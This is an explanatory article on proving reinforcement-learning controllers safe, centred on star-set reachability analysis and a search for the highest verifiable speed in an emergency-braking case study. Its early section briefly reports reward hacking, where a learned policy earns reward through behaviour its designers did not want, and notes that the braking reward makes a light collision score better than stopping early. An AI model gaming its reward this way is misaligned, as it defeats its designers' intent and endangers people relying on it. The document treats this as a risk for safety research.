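# Finding the initial conditions for which a reinforcement-learning controller is provably safe

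## What it means to prove a learned controller safe

Safety verification is the attempt to prove, before a machine goes into service, that it cannot enter a state its designers want to rule out. The machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes governed by software, such as a car with automatic braking, an aircraft on autopilot, or an insulin pump that calculates its own doses. In some of them the software is now a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody wrote down the rule by which it brakes or steers. Such a controller may stop a car before an obstacle from one combination of initial speed and distance but hit the obstacle from another. In this example, finding the initial conditions for which the controller is provably safe means identifying the combinations from which it always stops the car in time, and proving mathematically that it does so from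 every one of them.

### The closed loop

A control system has two parts. The plant is the physical part, which engineers describe by equations for how its state changes. The state is the list of numbers those equations need; for a braking car it can be as short as the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The controller takes in the state at regular intervals and returns a control input, for instance an acceleration. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one time step of this exchange as

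uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁),  xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ),

where N is the controller, P the plant, x the state and u the control input. Each part feeds the other, so the two form a closed loop, and when N is a neural network the whole is a neural network control system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, prefer the name neural feedback system and add a set of possible disturbances to every step, so that one state can have many successors.

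The networks in this field are mostly small feedforward ones, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Over any region of inputs where the same neurons stay positive, a ReLU network is therefore a linear map plus a constant. Most of the exact methods depend on this piecewise linear structure.

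Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The controller acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected score. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained an emergency brake this way, with a reward that penalised collisions, according to their impact, and stopping too far short of the obstacle. A good score is evidence that crashes are rare in training, but it does not rule them out. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that optimising a reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, also warn of reward hacking,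 where a policy earns reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

### Why simulation is not enough

Running a trained controller from many initial states and counting the failures can miss rare ones. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe a simulated humanoid that was trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling and still fell about once in 110,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall, a tester drawing starting postures at random would need more episodes than the training took. People usually test for less time than that, and would probably have concluded that the humanoid did not fall. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention systems where nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

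More computing time would help with rare failures, but an initial set such as "any speed between 25 and 26 metres per second" contains infinitely many states, and any finite number of runs leaves almost all of them untested. Runs can support a proof only if something else covers the untested states, such as a bound on how fast the outcome can change as the initial state changes (a Lipschitz constant). Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that samples the initial set densely and certifies the points in between with an estimate of that constant, so the certificate's reliability depends on the estimate.

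### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis works with sets of states from the start. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any state in the initial set and under any disturbance the model allows. Leaving disturbances out, one can write it step by step:

R₀ = X₀,  Rₖ₊₁ = { P(x, N(x)) : x ∈ Rₖ }.

Here X₀ is the initial set, and the horizon is the number of steps the analysis covers. If none of the sets R₀, R₁, …, up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, then no run that starts in X₀ reaches an unsafe state within the horizon.

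Computing these sets exactly is sometimes possible. A ReLU network turns a set with flat sides into finitely many such sets, and a linear plant keeps their sides flat, so Tran and colleagues could give an exact algorithm for this combination. But the pieces multiply from step to step, and for most nonlinear plants exact computation is impossible. The usual alternative is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. A method that guarantees this containment is sound, which Kresse and colleagues define as omitting no trajectory that the true system could take. Soundness is enough for a safety proof because every state the system can reach lies inside the computed set, so if that set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true one.

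The proof is about the equations, though. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, stress that the result carries over to the real machine only if the model captures all of the machine's behaviours, so they recommend models with uncertain inputs and parameters. A model that advances in discrete steps covers only the instants at which the controller acts, whereas Kresse and colleagues also enclose the states the system passes through between control updates.

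There are practical and theoretical reasons to prove safety only over a finite horizon. A car that has braked to a standstill, for example, will not hit a parked vehicle later. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that many failures occur within a known time if they occur at all, and that a model with drifting parameters may not stay valid forever. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, without a time limit, whether a neural network control system can reach a given set of states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Their proof encodes a simple kind of computer program in a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Each pass through the control loop executes one instruction, and the system reaches the target states exactly when the program halts. The plant only copies the control input into the next state, so the general problem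 is undecidable even with simple physics. Proofs for unlimited time exist in particular cases, but no method can find one for every safe system.

### Safe, unsafe and uncertain

A sound over-approximation can lead to two verdicts. If it stays clear of the unsafe states up to the horizon, the verdict for that initial set is safe. If it touches them, the verdict is uncertain, because the contact may come from the surplus in the computed set. The verdict unsafe needs different evidence, namely a concrete run from the initial set into the unsafe states. The search for such a run is falsification. (An exact reachable set would settle the matter either way.)

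Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example from their earlier work, in which a conventional switching algorithm controls insulin. For one setting of the controller, they established that a patient's blood glucose stays below 260 milligrams per decilitre for 24 hours. For another setting, they could not establish the bound. The patient in the second case may be in danger, or the computed set may be too large, and a doctor cannot tell which from the analysis alone.

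A small made-up system shows how a harmless controller can end up with this verdict. The state is a single number x, the plant adds the control input to x, and the controller returns −½·ReLU(x), so every positive x halves at each step. The initial set is [0, 1], and every x of −0.25 or less is unsafe. No run from this set ever goes below zero. But suppose the method stores only the ranges of x and the control input, and adds them as if any x could go with any input. At the first step it adds [0, 1] and [−0.5, 0] and gets [−0.5, 1], which includes unsafe states.

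| Step | True reachable set | Range computed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 0.125] | [−1.5, 1] |

The true set shrinks while the computed one grows, and the verdict is uncertain from the first step on. The computation loses the link between the state and the input. The controller returns −0.5 only when x is 1, but the computation also allows that input when x is 0. These errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's inflated set. Star sets, which Tran and colleagues use, are one way to keep the link.

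### Two problems

Tran and colleagues set out two tasks, and most later work on verified regions takes up one or both. The first is verification, which takes an initial set, a plant, a feedforward controller and a horizon, and must decide whether the safety requirement holds at every step up to the horizon for every initial state in the set. They state this task for linear plants in discrete time and allow the requirement to involve a nonlinear function of the state, such as the time left before a collision.

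The second task is to find what they call a safety-critical initial condition. This is the initial value of one chosen state variable, say the speed, at which the system may become unsafe when the initial conditions of the others are kept as they are. "May" means that safety can no longer be established at that value, whether or not anything goes wrong there. They also assume that the initial conditions of the different variables are independent of one another.

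Tran and colleagues solved the second problem by solving the first repeatedly, because they considered computing backward from the unsafe states generally intractable with a neural network in the loop. Their method starts with an initial set that verification shows to be safe, raises the upper bound of the chosen variable by a small amount δ, and verifies again. It repeats this until the result is uncertain, then keeps the last bound that passed.

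In the made-up system, with a horizon of one step, an initial set [0, c] gives the computed range [−c/2, c]. With δ = 0.1, the search passes c = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and stops at 0.5, where the range touches −0.25. With a horizon of two steps, the computed range widens to [−c, c] and the search stops at 0.3. Yet the controller is safe for every c and every horizon. Tran and colleagues put the error of the maximum found in this way at ±δ. That is correct for the point where the method can no longer prove safety, but it gives little information about the distance to the first real failure, which depends on how loose the over-approximation is.

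Stopping at the first uncertain verdict misses fewer safe initial sets than it may seem to, because the initial sets in the search are nested. If one contains a starting point that leads to a real failure, so do all the larger ones. A region beyond that failure could still be safe, but proving this requires verifying it as a separate initial set with its own lower bound. The verified region is the union of all the initial sets that pass, and repeating the search with other values of the fixed variables adds to it.

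### Three regions of initial states

For a given plant, set of unsafe states and time horizon, three regions of initial states are easy to confuse. The truly safe region contains the states from which the given controller avoids failure. The verified region contains the states for which some method has proved this. The avoidable region contains the states from which at least one controller, not necessarily the one under study, could avoid failure. If the method is sound, the verified region lies inside the truly safe region. The truly safe region lies inside the avoidable region because the given controller is one that succeeds from those states.

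For emergency braking, the avoidable region has a simple formula. Tran and colleagues estimated that their car needs about v/12.5 seconds of full braking to stop from v metres per second. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/25 metres. At 30 metres per second the stopping distance is 36 metres, so a car that begins braking 30 metres from the obstacle will hit it whatever the network does. Such a collision is not a failure of the controller, so they left these states out of their search.

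Kresse and colleagues call the set of states from which failure is inevitable the losing set. Computing it exactly can be intractable, and for sufficiently general systems the problem is undecidable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe how to compute its counterpart, the viability kernel, by solving a partial differential equation, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

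The gaps between the regions call for different remedies. If a state is truly safe but unverified, the analysis is too coarse, and a tighter set representation or a smaller initial set may make the proof possible. If the controller runs into an avoidable failure, the remedy is to change the controller. An uncertain verdict does not distinguish these cases, but a simulated failure shows that its starting state belongs to the second, provided that another controller could have avoided the failure. Even a poor controller can have a useful truly safe region, and *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) identifies the initial states from which a policy that is unsafe elsewhere stays within its limits.

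All three regions depend on the horizon, so comparing them is fair only when they share the same one. With a horizon of one second, a car three seconds away from an inevitable crash counts as safe, and a verifier can prove it safe.

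## Emergency braking: computing the states the car can reach

Tran and colleagues verified a system that stops a car in front of a stationary vehicle. A perception system detects the obstacle and measures its distance, and a neural network then sets the braking force fifteen times a second. They trained the network in CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving, and took their model of the car from the same simulator. The harder part was carrying a set of distances and speeds through the network and the car's equations, step after step, without the computed set growing too large to prove anything.

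### Training the brake

In each training episode, the car accelerated from rest to a random speed between 90 and 100 kilometres per hour (25 to 27.8 metres per second). It held that speed until the obstacle came within range, at roughly 100 metres, and then the network took control. The network therefore controlled the car at low speeds only in the later part of a braking manoeuvre.

The training algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits continuous actions such as braking force. It trains two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. It learns from a store of past steps, including steps that older versions of the controller took. The actor maps a state to an action, and the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate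 for that action.

Only the actor controls the car, so only the actor needs verifying. Its inputs are the distance d and the speed v, and it has two hidden layers, with 50 and 30 ReLU neurons. Its single output neuron, a ReLU capped at 1, gives the braking force T. The network has 1,711 weights and biases, very few by the standards of deep learning.

The reward at each step was

r = −α·I·[collision] − ((d − B)·β + λ)·[v = 0 and d > B],

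where a square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. I is the impulse of the collision, and the constants were α = 0.01, B = 5, β = 1.6 and λ = 20. A car that stops 10 metres short of the obstacle loses 5 × 1.6 + 20 = 28 points. A car that stops within 5 metres without touching the obstacle loses nothing, and braking itself is free. A collision costs a hundredth of its impulse, so an impact below 2,000 in the simulator's units costs less than stopping too early, which costs at least 20 points. Under this reward a light bump can score better than an overcautious stop.

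In one run after 1,000 training episodes, the network took over when the car was 97.3 metres from the obstacle and moving at 25.55 metres per second. The car stopped 128 steps (8.53 seconds) later, 1.88 metres from the obstacle. Full braking would have stopped it in about 2 seconds and 26 metres. The network brakes gently and uses nearly all the available distance, which the reward encourages.

### The car as two linear equations

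With a time step Δt of 1/15 second, the plant is

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − Δt·vₖ,  vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + Δt·uₖ,

where u is the acceleration, negative when the car brakes. At 25.5 metres per second the car covers 1.7 metres per step. The distance equation uses the speed at the start of the step and ignores the slowing within it. Over a complete stop from 25.55 metres per second this adds about 0.85 metres of travel, so the error is on the cautious side.

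The controller returns a braking force, but the plant needs an acceleration. Tran and colleagues bridged the gap with another network of 80 neurons, which they trained to convert the force and the current speed into an acceleration. Writing N for the controller and K for this conversion network, the control input at each step comes from

T = N(d, v),  u = K(T, v).

The controller, the conversion network and the plant all use the car's speed. Any method that does not preserve which speed goes with which braking force will therefore overestimate the set of states the car can reach.

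To check the model, they ran it in Simulink, a simulation program, from the same initial state as a CARLA run and found that the two runs matched very well. They judged the match from plotted curves and did not bound the difference numerically.

### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors s₁, …, sₘ and linear constraints on the weights α₁, …, αₘ:

Θ = { c + α₁s₁ + … + αₘsₘ : Cα ≤ q }.

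The matrix C and the vector q hold the constraints, one per row. Every bounded convex polyhedron can take this form, as Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that brought star sets to neural networks. (A convex polyhedron is a set with flat sides and no dents.)

One initial set in the braking study contains distances from 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. As a star it has

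c = (97.25, 25.35),  s₁ = (0.25, 0),  s₂ = (0, 0.15),  −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1.

Each pair (α₁, α₂) represents one initial state. If the computation keeps the same variables throughout, the pair also identifies the run that started from that state.

The computation relies mainly on two operations. An affine map multiplies every point by a matrix W and adds a vector b, as a network layer does before applying its activation functions. For a star, the new centre is Wc + b, the new basis vectors are Ws₁, …, Wsₘ, and the constraints do not change. If the car coasts for one step, the centre moves to (95.56, 25.35), s₁ stays the same, and s₂ becomes (−0.01, 0.15). Because the first entry of s₂ is now negative, the faster cars in the set are slightly closer to the obstacle.

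The other operation cuts the set along a flat boundary and keeps the points with h·x ≤ g, a half-space. Substituting the star's formula for x gives

α₁(h·s₁) + … + αₘ(h·sₘ) ≤ g − h·c,

which is one more linear constraint on the weights. The centre and the basis vectors stay put. To keep only speeds up to 25.35 in the initial star, for example, one adds α₂ ≤ 0.

Linear programming, the standard technique for optimising a linear expression under linear constraints, finds the largest and smallest values of a coordinate over a star. It also shows whether a star is empty, meaning that no choice of weights satisfies all the constraints.

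### Passing a star through a ReLU network

The exact computation goes through the network layer by layer. It applies the layer's weights and biases as an affine map and then handles the ReLU functions one neuron at a time. For neuron i:

1. Find the range of xᵢ over the star. If it is never negative, leave the star alone. If it is never positive, set xᵢ to zero throughout.
2. If the range includes both signs, cut the star into a part with xᵢ ≥ 0 and a part with xᵢ < 0.
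3. Keep the part with xᵢ ≥ 0 as it is. Multiply the other part by the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry changed to zero, which flattens it onto xᵢ = 0.

*Star-Based Reachability Analysis* illustrates the split with a square in which both coordinates run from −1 to 1. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0 leaves the right half as a rectangle and flattens the left half into the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The same operation on x₂ splits both pieces, producing four stars: the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), two of its edges and the corner (0, 0).

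The edges and the corner are redundant as a set of outputs because the square contains them. An earlier algorithm with polyhedra, from Tran, Musau and colleagues' *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, deletes such pieces to save time. A closed-loop analysis with stars must keep them, because two pieces can overlap as sets of control inputs and still belong to different states of the car, which lead to different later states.

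The braking controller's capped output neuron needs up to three pieces instead of two: below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) later developed exact and approximate star methods for more piecewise linear functions.

In the worst case every neuron doubles the number of stars, so N neurons produce 2ᴺ stars, and the controller's 80 hidden neurons produce more than 10²⁴. The actual number is usually far smaller, because over a small set of inputs most neurons keep the same sign and need no cut.

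A cheaper treatment avoids the cuts altogether. If a neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and r > 0, the method adds a new variable y for the output and requires

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ r(x − l)/(r − l).

These three lines enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. Each layer then produces a single star, with one extra variable and three extra constraints for every neuron whose input could be positive or negative. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For one safety property, the exact method decided all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds, while the triangle method took 52 seconds and left 16 undecided. The braking study uses a different approximation, which passes each set through the networks exactly and simplifies it only after computing the plant's movement.

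### Why the variables must be shared

The earlier made-up system, in which every positive x halves at each step, illustrates the benefit of the common weights. Its equation is x′ = x − u with u = ReLU(0.5x), and x starts in [1, 2].

As a star, x = 1.5 + 0.5α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The neuron's input is 0.75 + 0.25α, which is always positive, so u = 0.75 + 0.25α as well. Subtracting gives

x′ = (1.5 + 0.5α) − (0.75 + 0.25α) = 0.75 + 0.25α,

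whose range is [0.5, 1], exactly the true one. The subtraction works because α means the same thing in both expressions. Treating x and u as independent ranges gives [0, 1.5] instead.

At the next step the star becomes 0.375 + 0.125α, which is exact again, while the independent ranges spread further.

| Step | True set | Star | x and u treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
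| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |

If the initial set is instead [−1, 1], with x = α, the ReLU splits it at α = 0. Where α ≥ 0, the input is 0.5α and the next state is 0.5α, between 0 and 0.5. Where α < 0, the input is zero and the next state is α, between −1 and 0. The two resulting stars together cover [−1, 0.5], which is again exact, while treating the state and input ranges as independent gives [−1.5, 1]. Each piece of the control set keeps a constraint that identifies the states that produce it.

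### The reachability algorithm

Tran and colleagues turn this into a general procedure, their Algorithm 1, for a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu. Take one star of current states, with centre c, basis matrix S (the basis vectors as columns) and constraints P. The controller maps it to a union of stars of control inputs. The j-th of these has its own centre c̃ⱼ, basis matrix S̃ⱼ and constraints P̃ⱼ, but the same weights α. The matching star of next states has

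centre Ac + Bc̃ⱼ,  basis matrix AS + BS̃ⱼ,  constraints P̃ⱼ.

So the algorithm adds the two centres and adds the corresponding basis vectors. P̃ⱼ contains all the old constraints plus those from the cuts, which restricts the old states to the ones that lead to this control input. The algorithm does this for every piece of the control set and every current star, and repeats the procedure up to the horizon.

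The exact scheme passes every star to the next step, so the number of stars tends to grow. The approximate scheme replaces the stars after each step with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them all, and starts the next step from that box. Finding the box takes only linear programs for the lowest and highest value of each state variable. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the stars, would fit more closely, but it takes a lot of computation.

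Enclosing the set in a box discards the relation between distance and speed at the end of each step. The algorithm still uses the relation between state and control input within the step, before it forms the box. For the coasting car above, the loss is small. After one step, the true set reaches a distance of 95.80 metres at the top speed of 25.5 metres per second, and the box extends to 95.82 metres.

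While the car coasts, these extra corners do not widen the range of distances. The nearest states are those that started nearest and drove fastest, so the true set already contains the combination of distance and speed that produces the next minimum. The same holds for the maximum, which comes from the slowest cars that started farthest away. Once the car brakes, the box's range need not match the true range exactly, but the match during coasting makes it plausible that boxes work well in this model.

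The braking loop needs one extra step because it has two networks. After the controller has produced a star of braking forces, the speed can still be expressed in the same weights. Stacking the two expressions gives a star of pairs (T, v), which is the exact input set for the conversion network. Tran and colleagues implemented their algorithms in *NNV*, a MATLAB toolbox. According to the toolbox's own description, *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, the braking example comes with a custom control loop because it contains several networks.

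### Why polyhedra and intervals failed after two steps

Before using stars, the same research group worked with polyhedra described by their flat sides. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) computes the output of a ReLU layer by going through every pattern of active and inactive neurons. A layer of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ patterns. The later algorithm in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis* processes one neuron at a time, like the star version, and skips neurons whose sign is fixed.

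Polyhedra are slow to push through a layer because the computation keeps converting between a description by sides and a description by corners. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis* reports that exact stars ran more than 70 times faster than polyhedra on the aircraft networks. On the braking system, polyhedra failed for a reason other than speed, even though they describe a single network's output exactly.

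The output polyhedron contains only braking forces, so the method loses the connection between each force and the speed that produced it. To form the input to the conversion network, it has to pair every force with every speed, including hard braking for a slow car far away and light braking for a fast car close by. It loses the connection again in the plant equation, where it pairs every resulting acceleration with every speed.

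The plant equation shows why the error does not correct itself. If speed and acceleration count as independent, the width of the next speed range is

width(v′) = width(v) + Δt·width(u).

The computed range of speeds can never become narrower, even though the real speeds may draw closer together because faster cars brake harder.

Interval methods also lose the relations between values inside the network. *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis* gives the example of a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. For inputs between 0 and 2, the true range of the first output is [0, 0.5], but enclosing each layer's values in a box gives [0, 2.5], which is five times as wide after only two layers. Cutting the input set into smaller pieces reduces the error but requires more runs.

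Tran and colleagues ran all the methods on the braking system, starting from distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The polyhedron and interval results became too large to be useful after two steps, about 0.13 seconds of driving. The stars stayed tight for all 50 steps.

### Time and accuracy

The exact scheme took 831 seconds for 50 steps, and the approximate scheme took 104 seconds. These 2019 results are from a PC with a four-core 2.6-gigahertz processor and 32 gigabytes of memory.

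| Steps | Exact stars (s) | Approximate stars (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.47 | 10.07 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 32.24 | 21.09 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 162.95 | 42.86 | 3.80 |
| 30 | 400.13 | 63.98 | 6.25 |
| 40 | 532.10 | 83.30 | 6.39 |
| 50 | 831.00 | 104.44 | 7.96 |

The approximate scheme takes about 2 seconds per step throughout the run because every step starts from one box. The exact scheme takes about 2.5 seconds per step over the first five steps and about 30 seconds per step over the last ten, because the number of stars it has to process grows. This growth is far below the theoretical worst case, in which one pass through the networks could produce more stars than any computer can store.

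Tran and colleagues used the exact sets to measure the error of the approximations, taking the largest distance between the approximate and exact bounds of each variable. For the approximate star scheme, the error was almost zero over the first 45 steps and very small over the last five. On this system, the boxes gave nearly the same bounds as the exact sets in an eighth of the time. But the test set was only half a metre wide in distance and 0.3 metres per second in speed. A larger set would cross more of the points where neurons change sign, leaving more for the box to approximate.

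Fifty steps also cover only 3.3 seconds. In the test run from nearly the same starting point, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, so these reachable sets end while the car is still moving. Tran and colleagues extended the computation to 60 steps for their safety verdict, which is based on the time left before a collision.

### Limits of the method

In 2019 the exact scheme covered only feedforward networks with ReLU or saturating activations and discrete-time linear plants. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent bend the sides of a set, and the 2020 version of *NNV* handled them only by over-approximation. For nonlinear plants, Tran and colleagues used an existing over-approximation method. In their comparison, they reported that the star method could handle controllers of up to 200 neurons, compared with 500 for a rival method that uses polynomial approximations.

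Even the exact sets are exact only for the model. The plant equations were fitted to a simulator's behaviour, and the conversion network is a learned approximation of how the simulated car responds to its brakes. The analysis adds no margin for the difference between the model and CARLA, or between CARLA and a real car on a wet road. It also assumes that the controller receives the true distance and speed, so the equations include no perception error. An error of two metres would exceed the 1.88-metre gap the car left in the test run.

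The example has also changed since publication. In the toolbox's current documentation, VeriVITAL's *Control Systems*, the braking controller is a chain of an input normaliser, the trained network, a conversion network and an output scaler. The plant has acceleration as a third state variable, alongside distance and speed. Anyone who reruns the example should check which model it uses before comparing the result with the 2019 figures.

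## Emergency braking: searching for the highest safe speed

After computing the reachable sets, Tran and colleagues needed a test for whether a state was dangerous. They required that, at every step, the time left before a collision be longer than the time the car would need for an emergency stop. Checking only for contact with the obstacle would have been too weak, because the computation stops while many of the cars are still moving.

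### The time left before a collision

The time to collision (TTC) is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle if it kept its present acceleration. With distance d, speed v and acceleration u, it is the first t at which v·t + ½u·t² = d. A stationary car never arrives, and neither does one that is braking hard enough, so the TTC can be infinite. Tran and colleagues therefore worked with its inverse, which stays finite as long as the car has not reached the obstacle:

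- 1/TTC = v/d if u = 0
- 1/TTC = −u/(v − √(v² + 2ud)) if u ≠ 0 and v² + 2ud ≥ 0
- 1/TTC = 0 if v² + 2ud < 0, because the car stops before it reaches the obstacle

A higher value means a more urgent situation. For example, at the start of the sample run in the training simulator, a car that did not brake would have arrived after 3.8 seconds, so the inverse was 0.26 per second.

The comparison also uses the full-braking time, τ(v) ≈ v/12.5, estimated from a curve of how the simulated car stops at different speeds. This corresponds to a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary road tyres usually provide less than that even on a dry surface, so both the requirement and the physical limit below are more lenient than they would be for a real car.

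The requirement is TTC > τ(v), or equivalently 1/TTC < 12.5/v, at every step up to the horizon. It is easier to picture as a distance. Suppose the car is braking at a rate b between 0 and 12.5. In τ(v) seconds it covers v·τ − ½b·τ², so the requirement holds exactly when

d > (v²/12.5)·(1 − b/25).

To meet the requirement at 20 metres per second, a car must be at least 32 metres from the obstacle if it is not braking, 26.9 metres if it is braking at 4 metres per second squared, and 16 metres if it is braking fully. The physical stopping distance is 16 metres, so a car that meets the requirement always has room to stop. Some cars that violate it could also stop in time. For example, a car coasting at this speed 25 metres from the obstacle violates the requirement, although full braking would still prevent a collision.

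### From reachable sets to a verdict

Algorithm 2 in the study turns a sequence of reachable sets into a verdict. It takes a function g of the state and a set of unsafe values for g. For the braking car, g is the inverse TTC. (The acceleration in the formula comes from the two networks, which compute it from distance and speed, so g depends only on the state.) The algorithm then works through the steps in order:

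1. Find the smallest and the largest value of g over the reachable set at step k.
2. If the interval between them contains an unsafe value, return "uncertain" and stop.
3. Otherwise move on to step k + 1, and return "safe" once the last step has passed.

Finding the extremes is the difficult part because g is nonlinear. If an optimiser settled on a local maximum below the true one, the algorithm could return "safe" for a dangerous set. The braking example allows a simpler calculation. Tran and colleagues estimated the inverse TTC from the ranges of distance, speed and acceleration in each reachable set. The inverse TTC rises as the distance shrinks, the speed increases or the braking weakens, so its largest value over those ranges always occurs at the shortest distance, highest speed and weakest braking.

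That corner may not correspond to any real state. For example, two cars might both be travelling at 20 metres per second, one 25 metres away and braking at 10 metres per second squared, the other 30 metres away and braking at 4. The nearer car will stop after 20 metres, so its inverse TTC is zero. The farther car has an inverse TTC of 0.54, below its threshold of 12.5/20 = 0.625. But the corner of the ranges combines 25 metres with the weaker braking, which gives 0.68. This is above the threshold, so the verdict is uncertain. Star sets preserve the link between distance and braking through both networks, but a check that uses only the ranges discards it at the end.

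The way the threshold is applied also makes the check more conservative. Tran and colleagues compared the largest inverse TTC with the threshold at the largest speed, max(1/TTC) < 1/τ(max v), even though these can come from different states. Suppose a set contains a coasting car 20 metres away at 15 metres per second and another 30 metres away at 19. Their inverse TTCs are 0.75 and 0.63, below their respective thresholds of 0.83 and 0.66, so both meet the requirement. The comparison still fails because 0.75 is greater than 0.66. This can happen even when the reachable set is exact.

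They could have avoided this second loss within their own framework by using the product τ(v)/TTC as g. This product is also a nonlinear function of the state, and it must stay below 1, so the check would compare each state with its own threshold. With exact reachable sets and an exact maximum, a failed check would mean a real violation in the model, and the verdict could be "unsafe" instead of "uncertain".

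The cautious comparison was good enough for the narrow initial set used to compare the methods. At the start, even a car coasting from the worst corner of that set has an inverse TTC of 0.26, below the threshold of 0.49. The computed values stayed below the threshold for all 60 steps, or 4 seconds.

### What full braking could achieve

Tran and colleagues searched only among initial conditions with d > v²/25, the distance full braking needs. The highest speed that full braking can handle from a distance d is therefore 5√d, which is 15.8 metres per second at 10 metres and 35 at 49 metres. They capped the speed at 35 metres per second, roughly 80 miles per hour, as a usual upper limit on highways. The perception system works up to 100 metres, and they assumed that the obstacle is at least 10 metres away when the network takes over. They divided the remaining region of distances and speeds into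 nine bands, each 10 metres wide.

They also set a minimum horizon for a proof, the full-braking time of τ(v)/Δt = 1.2·v steps. That is 30 steps at 25 metres per second and 42 at the speed cap, so the 50 steps they used in the search satisfy the rule at every speed. But the rule is based on the time an emergency stop takes, and the network took 128 steps to stop in the sample run.

### The search and its results

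In each band, the search raises the upper speed bound by δ at a time, computes the reachable sets for 50 steps and applies Algorithm 2. It stops at the first uncertain verdict and records the last bound that passed.

The table gives the nine speeds that Tran and colleagues found, in metres per second. The full-braking limit is 5√d at the near edge of the band, capped at 35. The last column is a further calculation from their plant equation and requirement. It gives the highest speed at which a car with no brakes would meet the requirement for all 50 steps.

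| Initial distance (m) | Verified speed | Full-braking limit | Verified as share of limit | Limit with no braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 | 25% | 2.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 22.4 | 31% | 5.3 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 | 29% | 7.6 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 31.6 | 32% | 9.7 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35 | 43% | 11.7 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 35 | 54% | 13.6 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 35 | 60% | 15.3 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 35 | 69% | 17.0 |
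| 90–100 | 26 | 35 | 74% | 18.7 |

The nine verified speeds add up to 134 metres per second, about half the 272 for the full-braking limits. The share is smallest near the obstacle. Part of the increase at longer distances comes from the cap, which lowers the full-braking limit at 90 metres from 47 metres per second. Without the cap, the share at 90 metres would be 55 per cent, still more than twice the share at the shortest distance.

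The near edge of each band limits the verified speed for the whole band. A car 19 metres away has the same speed limit as one at 10 metres, although full braking could stop it in time from almost 22 metres per second. Narrower bands would let the verified speed rise with distance within what is now a single band.

The table does not show how much of the missing half is due to the network braking late and how much to the analysis being conservative.

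### How many verification runs the search needs

The search time depends on δ. If δ were 1 metre per second and every search began with an upper bound of 1, the search in the 90–100 metre band would need 27 runs, 26 that pass and one that does not. The nine bands together would need 143 runs. At the run times measured on the narrow test set, that would take just over 4 hours with the approximate star scheme and about 33 hours with the exact one. Wider initial sets would probably take longer.

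Bisection finds the same speeds with fewer runs by testing a speed in the middle of the remaining range and discarding half the range after each verdict. For the 90–100 metre band, it would take six runs, testing upper bounds of 18 (safe), 27 (uncertain), and 22, 24, 25 and 26 (all safe).

Discarding half the range is justified only if the initial sets are nested, as they are in this search, and the verifier is monotone, meaning that it never proves a set safe while failing on one of its subsets. If the verifier were not monotone, an uncertain verdict at 27 would not rule out a pass at 30, and bisection could settle on the wrong boundary.

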